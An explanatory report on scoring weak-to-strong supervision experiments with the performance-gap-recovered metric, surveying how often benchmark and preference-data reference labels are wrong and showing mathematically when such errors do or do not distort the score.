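# Evaluating weak-to-strong supervision when the reference labels contain errors

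## How weak-to-strong experiments are scored

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when an AI model trained on labels from a less capable model becomes more accurate than that model. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "correct" or "incorrect" beside a proposed answer to a science question. Researchers study this because people may one day have to train and oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. They measure it by comparing each model's answers with an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes.

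Developers shape today's assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the kind they favour more likely. The method depends on judges who can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Relative to such a system, people would be "weak supervisors", the term used in OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

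The team at OpenAI could not directly study humans supervising a system they cannot fully check, so it built a smaller version of that situation. A small language model took the place of the human supervisor, and a much larger one took the place of the system. Because the tasks already have an answer key, the researchers can find out afterwards how well the large model did.

A large model trained on a small model's labels might learn to reproduce them, mistakes included, because the training rewards it for doing so. But the large model has usually acquired much of the relevant ability already, from pretraining on text, so the labels may only need to indicate which task is wanted. Burns and colleagues hoped to confirm this second possibility, in which imperfect labels could be enough to draw out an ability that the supervisor lacks.

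### The three training runs

Each experiment needs three fine-tuned models, meaning models first trained on general text and then trained further on a particular task.

The first is the *weak supervisor*, a small model that the researchers fine-tune on half of a dataset, using the answers recorded there. Its predictions for the other half are the weak labels. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues kept these labels as probabilities, such as "correct with probability 0.8" instead of "correct". They also kept examples with the same question or passage in the same half, so that the supervisor would not label examples closely related to those it was trained on.

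The second model is the *strong student*, a large model that the researchers fine-tune on the weak labels without giving it any of the recorded answers.

The third is the *strong ceiling*, the same large model fine-tuned this time on the recorded answers. Burns and colleagues intended its performance to represent everything the large model can do on the task. Despite the name, a student can score above it, because it is only another trained model.

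All three models then answer test questions that were not used in training. A model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the recorded ones.

### Performance gap recovered

The standard score combines the three accuracies into one number, the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes. For example, if the supervisor has an accuracy of 0.70, the student 0.82 and the ceiling 0.90, the PGR is (0.82 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.60. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

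Real results vary more widely. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a model with 14 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the supervisor scored 64.7% and the student 77.9%, against a ceiling of 93.4%, so the PGR was 0.46. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the student trained with one variant of the method scored 62.2%, below its supervisor's 64.9%, so the PGR was −0.11.

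Scores can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1 when the supervisor and the ceiling are nearly equal, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, reported a PGR of 1,537.5% in one experiment on preference data. This means the student improved on its supervisor by more than fifteen times as much as the ceiling did, but a figure that large mostly reflects how small the gap between supervisor and ceiling was.

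PGR can be computed with measures other than accuracy. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments with openly available models, used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Its supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and its student had 8 billion. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. The group excluded four other datasets because all three models scored above 0.999 on them.

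### The first results, and the score's later use

Burns and colleagues ran their experiments on three kinds of task, using models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

The first was a collection of 22 language datasets covering science questions, reading comprehension, sentiment, moral judgment and other subjects. The team turned every dataset into a two-way classification task. For multiple-choice questions, they paired the question with one candidate answer at a time and asked whether that answer was correct. For example, the question of what disease occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated gets the label 1 when paired with "cancer" and 0 when paired with a wrong answer. The team kept as many right answers as wrong ones for each question and balanced the test sets, so that guessing would score 50%.

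The second task was to find the best move in a chess puzzle. The team drew 50,000 puzzles to train the weak supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for testing. Here the model had to produce the move itself, and it scored a point only if its move matched the recorded one.

The last task came from the company's own work on ChatGPT. A *reward model* predicts which of two replies a person will prefer, and developers use its predictions to train an assistant. Each example in the data was a conversation with two possible replies and a label showing which one a human labeller preferred.

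Students outscored their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the weak labels, raised the typical recovery to nearly 80%. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the ChatGPT preference task, they usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

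Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the language tasks and the preference data among their open questions. The models and training procedure were much the same in both, but the tasks differed, as did how the recorded answers were produced.

Researchers still use this score, and the numbers have risen considerably. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed training methods, tested them and received a PGR for each attempt. On a chat preference dataset, two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of the same project for general readers, adds that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When the researchers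 tried one of the agents' methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

Errors in the reference labels matter more as the score rises. If a student recovers a tenth of the gap, a few errors are unlikely to change the conclusion that it fell far short. At 0.97, the remaining gap is so small that a few errors could account for all of it, in which case the student has already closed the gap.

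### Where the recorded answers enter

Papers on the subject usually call the recorded answers "ground truth" or "gold labels". Both names imply that the answers are correct, but some may be wrong, so this report uses two separate terms. The *true label* of an item is its correct answer, where one exists, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The *reference label* is the answer that the dataset records and the test treats as correct. If the two differ, the item has a *label error*.

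Reference labels do three jobs in a weak-to-strong experiment.

| Data | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's training set | Reference labels | Train the weak supervisor |
| Student's training set | Weak supervisor's predictions | Train the strong student |
| Ceiling's training set | Reference labels | Train the strong ceiling |
| Test set | Reference labels | Score all three models |

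EleutherAI also set aside a validation set with weak labels to decide when to stop training the student. The student never trains on reference labels, but its supervisor does, so if the people who wrote those labels had a consistent misconception, the supervisor can learn it and pass it on. The ceiling model can learn it directly because it trains on the reference labels. The test labels normally come from the same dataset, so when a model repeats the misconception, its answers are marked correct in the final score.

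Researchers usually split a single dataset into parts for training and testing, so all three accuracies measure agreement with one labelling process. They measure correctness only to the extent that its labels are correct. A researcher could in principle test on better labels than those used for training.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that nobody will have ground truth for tasks that humans cannot evaluate, and said they gave themselves access to it for scientific purposes. EleutherAI argued that even if a model does generalize in the desired direction, someone has to verify this, which requires a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. A milder form of the same requirement applies to the experiments themselves. It is fairly easy to use the reference labels to rank a supervisor that is wrong a third of the time, but harder to use them to rank a student that is about as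 reliable as the labels.

### Three kinds of answer key

How far a reference label can be trusted depends on where it came from, and the original experiments drew on very different sources.

People hired by researchers wrote or answered the questions in many of the language datasets, including SciQ, which was crowdsourced. Most SciQ questions have a correct answer that could be checked in a textbook, so a label that differs from it is wrong. Other datasets are less clear-cut. In one part of ETHICS, a set of moral judgments, the model must decide whether an excuse is valid, and reasonable people can disagree.

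Converting questions to two-way items also changes the effect of a mistake in the original key. In a constructed example, the key to a four-option question marks the wrong option as correct. That option becomes an item with label 1 when its true label is 0. The conversion also keeps one of the other three options, with label 0, and if that option is chosen at random, it has a one-in-three chance of being the correct answer. Each mistake in the key therefore produces one label error and sometimes a second. Over many such questions, a key that is wrong 3% of the time gives a test set in which 2% of the labels are wrong.

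The chess puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website. According to Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, each solution is the unique best next move, as determined by a leading chess engine. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that Lichess searched 200 million games between its users with the engine Stockfish. According to Lichess' *New Puzzles are here!*, the site analyzed each puzzle position to 40 million nodes (roughly, positions examined) and tried to ensure a single clear solution. This is probably the most dependable of the three answer keys, but it still comes from a finite search, and if a puzzle had a second, equally good move, a student that chose it would get no credit.

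Preference data are the hardest to treat as an answer key, because the reference label records which reply one labeller preferred, and another labeller might have chosen differently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study, reported that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth and that labellers often disagreed even when they understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes a later, more carefully managed effort, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

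A rough hypothetical calculation suggests what that figure could mean for a test score. Suppose that one reply in every pair is better, and that each labeller picks it with the same probability, independently of the others. If each labeller is right about 84% of the time, two labellers agree 72.6% of the time. A reward model that always picked the better reply would then score about 84% against one labeller's choices, and the labeller's mistakes on the other 16% would look like the model's. These assumptions are generous, since some pairs may have no better reply.

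### Two kinds of mistake

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in a two-way task it often matters whether a source tends to label negative items positive or positive items negative. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive items that a source labels positive, and *specificity* is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative. In a hypothetical test with 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, one labeller accepts 475 of the right answers and rejects 375 of the wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.95, its specificity 0.75 and its accuracy 0.85. A second labeller with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95 has the same accuracy, but most of its mistakes are right answers rejected rather than wrong answers accepted.

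Sensitivity and specificity are defined relative to the true label, so reference labels have them just as models do. The reference labels alone are not enough to calculate their own sensitivity or specificity. Comparing a model with the reference labels therefore shows only how often it agrees with labels whose error rates are unknown.

Errors in the reference labels make PGR harder to interpret. On a mislabelled item in a two-way task, a model is marked wrong if it gives the correct answer and right if it repeats the label's error. This applies to the student, the supervisor and the ceiling, so label errors can change all three accuracies at once and by different amounts. A PGR above 1, which means that a student trained on a weaker model's labels outscored the same model trained on the reference labels, has several possible explanations. The student may actually be better, the draw of test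 items may have favoured it by chance, or the ceiling may have been trained on faulty reference labels.

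## What makes a reference label wrong, and how often it happens

The effect of label errors on a test depends on their cause as well as their number. An isolated slip affects one question, but a faulty labelling procedure can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of items, and a model trained on those items can learn it. Land and Bikel (2026) searched seven benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) for wrong labels and read the most suspicious items themselves. The examples below come from their paper, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

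### Five kinds of bad label

The simplest kind of label error is a slip. In one question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in total in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the recorded answer is 150 because the worked solution in effect gives Nancy one apple a day. Learning arithmetic from other questions would not lead a model to repeat this mistake.

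Other errors follow from the rule that produced the labels. RewardBench tests reward models on pairs of replies, one labelled better and the other worse. For some items, the reply labelled better is the one written for the question shown, and the reply labelled worse was written for a slightly different question. In one of these, a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The reply written for that question gives advice such as using a smooth surface and a compatible material. The reply written for the other question is labelled worse, although it is much more useful. It recommends a glue stick, a hotter printing bed, slower printing and levelling the bed.

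Researchers often build new datasets from old ones, and errors carry over. In one calculus problem, a hawk drops its prey, and the solver must find how far the prey travels along its curved path to the ground. The correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, includes a ten-option version of the problem. Its answer key gives 198.7 metres, although 209.1 is also an option. JudgeBench, a test for AI systems that judge other systems' answers, reuses the question and its answer key. It presents two replies, one concluding 198.7 and the other 202.7. Both are wrong, but a judge gets credit only for preferring the first.

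In many recent datasets a model assigned the labels, so the labels include its misjudgments. Another RewardBench item asks about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 scored one reply 7 or 8 out of 10 and the other 5 or 6, and those scores determined the label. The lower-scoring reply is short and accurate. The higher-scoring reply lists 13 points, including the claim that women normally take the lead in business meetings, which is the reverse of the actual norm.

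Finally, some questions have more than one defensible answer. In a GSM8K problem, James hires a horse-drawn carriage for four hours and gets the first hour free. The first paid hour costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If the price doubles every hour, he pays 15 + 30 + 60 = $105. If every later hour costs twice as much as the first paid one, he pays 15 + 30 + 30 = $75. The recorded answer is $75, but 107 of 134 models answered $105.

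An ambiguous item has no single true label, so it is not a label error in the same sense as the others. Changing the key to $105 would only move the lost point from one reading to the other. It is better to reword the question, drop it or accept both answers. Some statistical models, discussed later, treat the disagreement itself as information. Auditors have good reason to count ambiguous items, because a model that takes the unrecorded reading loses a point. But a total that combines them with wrong answers measures something broader than label error.

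### Flagged and confirmed errors

Carefully rereading a large dataset takes a lot of work, so most audits have two steps. First, a program or a group of models flags suspicious items. Then people, or another model, decide which of those items are wrong.

The number of labels flagged as wrong can be much higher than the number that are wrong. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test of knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, experts reviewed 462 flagged questions, corrected 112 and left the other 350 unchanged, so about three quarters of the flags were false alarms. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of an AI auditor examined the 1,047 test labels of MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. At least four of the five copies found a problem with 279 of the labels, or 26.6%. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all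 seven reviews. That is encouraging, but seven agreements in a row would still happen about one time in twenty if only 65% of the flags were right, so the rate of false alarms is still uncertain.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), an influential early audit, used crowd workers for the second step. An algorithm first flagged examples whose recorded label conflicted with a predicted one. Five workers then reviewed each flagged example and chose the recorded label, the predicted label, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the recorded label, the example counted as an error. The total therefore included examples on which the workers reached no majority and some where both labels fitted.

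Gema and colleagues later applied expert review to MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, and published a re-annotated version, MMLU-Redux. According to Land and Bikel, the errors in MMLU were substantial enough to change model rankings.

### Wrong answers and badly posed questions

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) separate wrong answers from bad questions most clearly. They started with fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored so high that researchers blamed the remaining mistakes on the labels. They wanted to produce "platinum" versions, clean enough that a reliable model could score 100%. They gave each question to several leading models, then reviewed by hand every question that at least one model got wrong.

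When the question was sound but the recorded answer was wrong, they corrected the answer. For example, one problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the recorded answer is 2. They removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as one that starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls".

The table adds up their counts for the fourteen text benchmarks. It omits the fifteenth, a set of questions about images, because they had to redo all of its labels in a new format.

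| Type of benchmark | Questions | Badly posed | Wrong recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (6 sets) | 1,312 | 76 | 7 |
| Logic (3 sets) | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| Reading tables (1 set) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension (3 sets) | 750 | 193 | 16 |
| Resolving pronouns (1 set) | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3,062 | 310 | 26 |

Badly posed questions made up 10.1% of the total and wrong answers only 0.8%. Reading comprehension was the worst category, largely because many of its questions have more acceptable answers than anyone could list. One of the three sets also includes deliberately unanswerable questions, some of which make little sense. For example, a worker wrote "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question.

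These counts are lower bounds because when every model gave the recorded answer, no one reread the question, and that answer could still have been wrong. Any audit that rechecks only disputed items has the same limit, which can bias corrected scores.

In the sample of 300 GSM8K questions, 26 were badly posed and one had a wrong answer, for a total of 9%. (Later papers usually quote about 5%.) Even defects on this scale can change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it.

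### Finding wrong labels from the pattern of answers

Another way to flag questions requires only a record of which models were marked right on each one. It comes from educational testing, where stronger students should answer a good question correctly more often than weaker ones. If the strongest models keep being marked wrong on a question that weaker models are marked right on, the reference label may be wrong.

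Truong and colleagues used simple versions of this idea. One of their measures is the correlation between models' success on a question and their total scores. If a single total score summarizes a model's ability, this correlation should be positive for every question, so a negative value suggests that the question may be flawed. They applied their measures to nine benchmarks and had experts inspect the flagged questions. The experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them.

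Land and Bikel fitted a fuller model from item response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. In their version, the probability that a model's answer matches the reference label is

P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The other four quantities describe the item. Its difficulty, b, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its lower and upper limits, and a sets how steep the curve is. The lower limit, c, is the probability of a match for a very weak model, which is often close to the chance of guessing correctly. The upper limit, d, is that probability for an arbitrarily strong model.

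The useful quantity for finding wrong labels is d. On a hard question with a correct key, weak models do badly but the strongest ones succeed, so d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, models give the recorded answer less often as they get better. Setting d to 0 produces this pattern, because the formula reduces to c × (1 − σ(a(θ − b))), which falls towards zero as ability rises.

To estimate these quantities, Land and Bikel collected answers to 20,986 items from 114 models dating from 2023 to 2026. They set aside 1,822 items that could not help the estimate, mostly because all the general-purpose models had given the same answer. They then estimated each model's ability from the items on which better models did better. They fitted each item's curve twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fit the answers better. They flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164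 items, about 5%.

To check how many flags were right, they gave GPT-5.4 the arguments other models had made for and against each recorded answer. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding the subjective ones, it judged 95% to be mislabelled.

That difference is large, but the flags still missed many bad items. Three percent of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items is about 550 bad items, compared with about 700 among the flagged ones. By GPT-5.4's judgment, between 6% and 7% of all the items were mislabelled or subjective.

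These are a model's judgments, and GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the models whose disagreement produced the flags. Removing it from the 114 models left the ranking of suspicious items almost unchanged, but this shows only that the flags did not depend on its answers. Land and Bikel read the items with the strongest flags by hand and found GPT-5.4 accurate in many cases, though it sometimes favored the recorded answer when neither answer was clearly better.

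The method can also flag correct labels on very hard questions. Weak models sometimes guess at random on these while stronger ones settle on the same tempting wrong answer, so the curve looks just like that of a mislabelled question. Land and Bikel suspected this had happened with six flagged questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and validated.

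The share of flagged items varied greatly with how each dataset's makers had produced the labels. It was below 1% for multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems, 4% for RewardBench, and 10% for its successor, RewardBench 2. It reached 32% in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, another test for reward models. Each item in that section pairs a good but heavily shortened reply, which is labeled correct, with a long reply that contains a planted error. The shortening often removed so much that the long reply was better despite its error. For example, one reply labeled correct only restates the user's request for a program in a sentence.

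Only 5 of 1,296 GSM8K items had flags, far below the 9% that Vendrow and colleagues found. The two audits roughly agree about wrong answers, which were one in 300 in the hand-checked sample. Most of the difference probably comes from badly posed questions. Strong models can often guess the intended meaning of a vague question, and then the pattern of answers looks normal.

Benchmarks made only of difficult questions may be especially prone to wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks whose makers had kept the pictures that models failed to classify. A model that classifies a mislabelled picture correctly is marked wrong, so this selection method also collects mislabelled pictures. On one such set, 36 models not used in the selection had an accuracy of 22%, and 48% of their errors were on mislabelled pictures.

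### Preference data

HH-RLHF is a public dataset of human preferences between pairs of replies, much like the ChatGPT comparisons in the original weak-to-strong experiments. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited its test set of 8,552 pairs in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*.

Song and colleagues first measured the probability that a 9-billion-parameter model assigned to the human's choice in each pair. They measured it again after showing the model a similar conversation with its recorded preference, and repeated this with up to 15 such neighbours per pair. They flagged the 450 most extreme pairs, in which the human's choice looked implausible either from the start or after the model was shown a neighbour. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was wrong.

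Gemini confirmed 191 errors, some in the neighbours. In one case, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is all right to drive. The labeller preferred a reply suggesting that the user try driving first to see how it goes. The rejected reply advised against driving if the user felt drunk, and offered to call a taxi.

The 191 errors are 2.2% of the test set, but the true share of wrong labels could be much higher, because Gemini checked only a small part of the data. It judged the labels wrong for 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of random pairs. If its judgments of the random pairs were correct, nearly a fifth of all labels would be wrong.

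It is unclear whether to take this figure literally, because no person rechecked the labels and AI judges differ in how strict they are. Song and colleagues gave the flagged pairs to two more models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. All three judges reached the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. At least two confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38.

The audit also measured how often three other models disagreed with the human labels. They disagreed on 35% to 39% of pairs across the whole test set, 73% to 83% of the 191 errors that Gemini had confirmed, and 87% to 95% of the 38 unanimous errors.

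Part of this increase, however, comes from how Song and colleagues selected the pairs. The three models still disagreed with the human label on 53% to 61% of the flagged pairs whose labels Gemini had cleared. Those pairs are a fairer comparison than the whole test set, and they leave a gap of roughly 20 to 30 points. Part of that gap also comes from one group of language models agreeing with another.

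Song and colleagues used a related method on HelpSteer2, whose replies have helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They searched the top-rated training examples for suspicious replies that resembled a reply with a very low rating. Gemini classified the ratings as truly contradictory in 18 of the 70 resulting pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a random comparison group. In one pair, both replies contained invented research studies, but one was rated 4 and the other 1. The audit does not estimate how common such contradictions are across the dataset.

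### When the labels limit the score

Correcting labels should help most when models are already very accurate. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied a task in which a system chooses the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. They started from a test set of 4,917 items that other researchers had corrected in 2022.

Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered each item. Three professional lexicographers then independently examined the 363 items for which at least six variants disputed the recorded meaning, without knowing which meaning was recorded. At least two lexicographers agreed on a new label for 211 of these items and on the old label for 96. The researchers removed the other 56 because either two or more lexicographers found no suitable answer or all three chose different answers.

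In one corrected example, "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth," the original label for "study" was the activity of investigating. The next sentence refers to "the report", and all three lexicographers chose the meaning of a written document.

Philippov and colleagues then scored the same predictions against the original labels, the 2022 version and their own version. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two recent language models and two specialized systems on each version.

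| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |

The specialized system SANDWiCH scored slightly higher than both language models on the original labels, but about ten points lower than them on the newest labels. Mistakes in the original labels accounted for at least two thirds of the language models' apparent errors.

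The selection method somewhat favours language models. Lexicographers could correct a label only if GPT-5.5 had flagged it, so any mistakes that GPT-5.5 shared with the old key remain. But Claude-Fable-5, which came out after the flagging was complete, gained 3.3 points from the last correction, almost as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8. GPT-5.5's role in choosing the items is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

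Even in expert review, the lexicographers agreed only moderately on the difficult items, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the dictionary's distinctions are too fine for trained readers to apply consistently.

### Datasets in weak-to-strong studies

Audits cover some of the datasets that weak-to-strong researchers use much more thoroughly than others. The largest audit is of HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short text. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine all 10,042 validation questions. It found a better answer than the recorded one in 1.1% of them and more than one correct answer in 8.0%. People annotated a sample of the same questions, and in most cases Gemini agreed with them about as much as they agreed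 with one another.

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. An earlier blog post, based on 300 questions, estimated that 36% of HellaSwag items contained errors. Gemini found spelling or grammar mistakes in the wrong options of 68.6% of the questions. Those mistakes are a defect because they can reveal which options are wrong, but they do not make the recorded answer incorrect. The 1.1% and, more loosely, the 8.0% are the relevant figures for how label errors affect a score.

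For Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations, the evidence is indirect. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment in which people rated how plausible each answer was for 125 validation questions. The recorded answers had an average rating of 3.86, while the highest-rated answer to each question averaged 3.98. The gap means that people rated another answer higher on some questions, but the number of such questions can't be worked out from the averages.

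Truong and colleagues examined nine benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. On the benchmark with the best result, 84% of their flags were right. This figure is not an error rate for OpenBookQA or any other dataset.

None of these audits gives an error rate for ETHICS or the Lichess puzzles. Chess labels should be relatively easy to check, since a longer engine search could test whether each recorded move is still the only good one. Anyone auditing ETHICS would first need to decide which of its moral questions have a single right answer.

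SciQ and BoolQ appear to have no published audit, even though both are common in weak-to-strong experiments. In the SciQ experiment described earlier, the strong ceiling scored 93.4%. Without an audit, we can't tell how much of the remaining 6.6% came from model errors and how much from label errors.

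## What label errors do to the recovery score

Random errors in a test set's labels leave PGR unchanged, even when they are very common. But a smaller number of errors that one model repeats and another avoids can make a student that beat its ceiling appear to fall short of it, or the reverse.

### Accuracy against a faulty key

*Cleaning Crowdsourced Labels Using Oracles For Supervised Learning* (Dolatshah, Teoh and colleagues) gives an example with five binary items. The model gets one item wrong, so its true accuracy is 4/5. The answer key is wrong about a different item, so the model and the key disagree on two items and the model's measured accuracy is 3/5. If the model's mistake had been on the same item as the key's, the two would have matched, because a binary item has only one wrong answer, and the model's measured accuracy would have been 5/5.

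The same reasoning works for a test set of any size. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, *e* the share of reference labels that are wrong, and *u* the share of items on which the model and the reference label are both wrong. These three numbers fix the size of all four possible groups of items:

| | Reference label right | Reference label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | a − e + u | e − u |
| Model wrong | 1 − a − u | u |

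The model scores a point when it agrees with the label, which happens in the top left and bottom right cells. Adding them gives

measured accuracy = a − e + 2u

Compared with its true accuracy, the model loses a point on each of the e − u items where it is right and the label is wrong, and gains one on each of the u items where both are wrong.

How much the score can change depends on u, which lies between zero and the smaller of e and the model's error rate. If the model makes more errors than the key, its measured accuracy can range from a − e, when the two never err on the same item, to a + e, when the model repeats every error in the key.

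Spam filter researchers ran into this problem early, because their best filters made fewer mistakes than the people who labelled the email. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) considered labels with an error rate of 6%. A filter that is truly wrong on 0.5% of messages could appear to be wrong on 5.5% to 6.5%, depending on how many of its errors fall on mislabelled messages. A filter that is truly wrong on 1% could appear to be wrong on 5% to 7%. The identity gives exactly these ranges. Because they overlap, the worse filter can appear to have the lower error rate.

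In remote sensing, where labels often come from people interpreting satellite images, Foody (2023, *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*) simulated a classifier that is right 80% of the time. One of the reference sets was wrong on 10% of items. For that set, the identity gives a measured accuracy of 0.74 if the label errors are unrelated to the classifier's errors, and 0.90 if they all fall on items the classifier also gets wrong. Foody concluded that, in general, unrelated errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is, and strongly correlated errors make it look better.

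### What survives in PGR

PGR uses only differences between accuracies, so a quantity that is the same for all three models drops out. Write "gain" for a model's true accuracy minus the weak supervisor's. Putting the identity into the formula gives

measured PGR = [student's gain + 2(u of student − u of supervisor)] / [ceiling's gain + 2(u of ceiling − u of supervisor)]

The error rate e no longer appears, though it still limits how large each u can be. The effect of the label errors on the score depends on how many of them each model repeats, so two test sets with the same error rate can give very different scores for the same three models.

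An error rate alone is therefore compatible with a wide range of true PGRs. In the SciQ experiment by Lang, Huang and Li, the measured PGR was 0.46. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of the test labels are wrong. If the supervisor and the ceiling repeated all of those errors and the student repeated none, the true PGR would be 0.67. If only the student repeated them, it would be 0.25. Both extremes are unlikely, but the three published accuracies are compatible with either.

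Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived bounds of this sort on a classifier's true error rate when its errors may be related to the labeller's. They also treated the much easier case where the errors are independent and the labeller's error rate is known. PGR behaves very well in that case.

### Why independent errors cancel

Independence here means that a model is no more and no less likely to be wrong on a mislabelled item than on any other. The share of items on which both are wrong is then the product of the two error rates, u = e(1 − a). Substituting this into the identity gives

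measured accuracy = a − e + 2e(1 − a) = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 10% of the reference labels are wrong (e = 0.10), for example, a perfect model scores 0.90, a coin toss scores 0.50, and a model that is always wrong scores 0.10. Label errors move scores towards 0.50, which lowers the score of any model that does better than chance.

Now subtract one model's measured accuracy from another's. The e at the front cancels, and the difference is (1 − 2e) times the true difference. This applies to the student's gain and to the ceiling's gain alike, so

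measured PGR = (1 − 2e)(student's gain) / (1 − 2e)(ceiling's gain) = true PGR

The proof requires that e not equal one half, because at that value the labels carry no information and every model scores 0.50. It also requires the label errors to be independent of each model's errors, but the three models may share any number of mistakes with one another.

In the first constructed case, the labels have an error rate of 0.10 and the errors are independent.

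| Model | True accuracy | u | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.70 | 0.030 | 0.660 |
| Strong student | 0.82 | 0.018 | 0.756 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.820 |

The true PGR is 0.12/0.20 = 0.60, and the measured PGR is 0.096/0.16 = 0.60. The label errors shift all three scores by between 4 and 8 points but leave the ratio unchanged. Labeling mistakes like the one about Marin's and Nancy's apples could produce this pattern, since nothing about the question leads a model to make the same mistake.

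The straight-line relation between true and measured accuracy is much older than weak-to-strong experiments. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use a general version of it for AI judges that mark other models' answers. If a judge accepts right answers with probability *s* and wrong answers with probability *f*, the share of answers it accepts is

s × a + f × (1 − a)

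Choi and colleagues trace the idea to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. An answer key with independent errors is equivalent to a judge with s = 1 − e and f = e. The judge's errors don't change PGR as long as s and f differ from each other and each is the same for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling.

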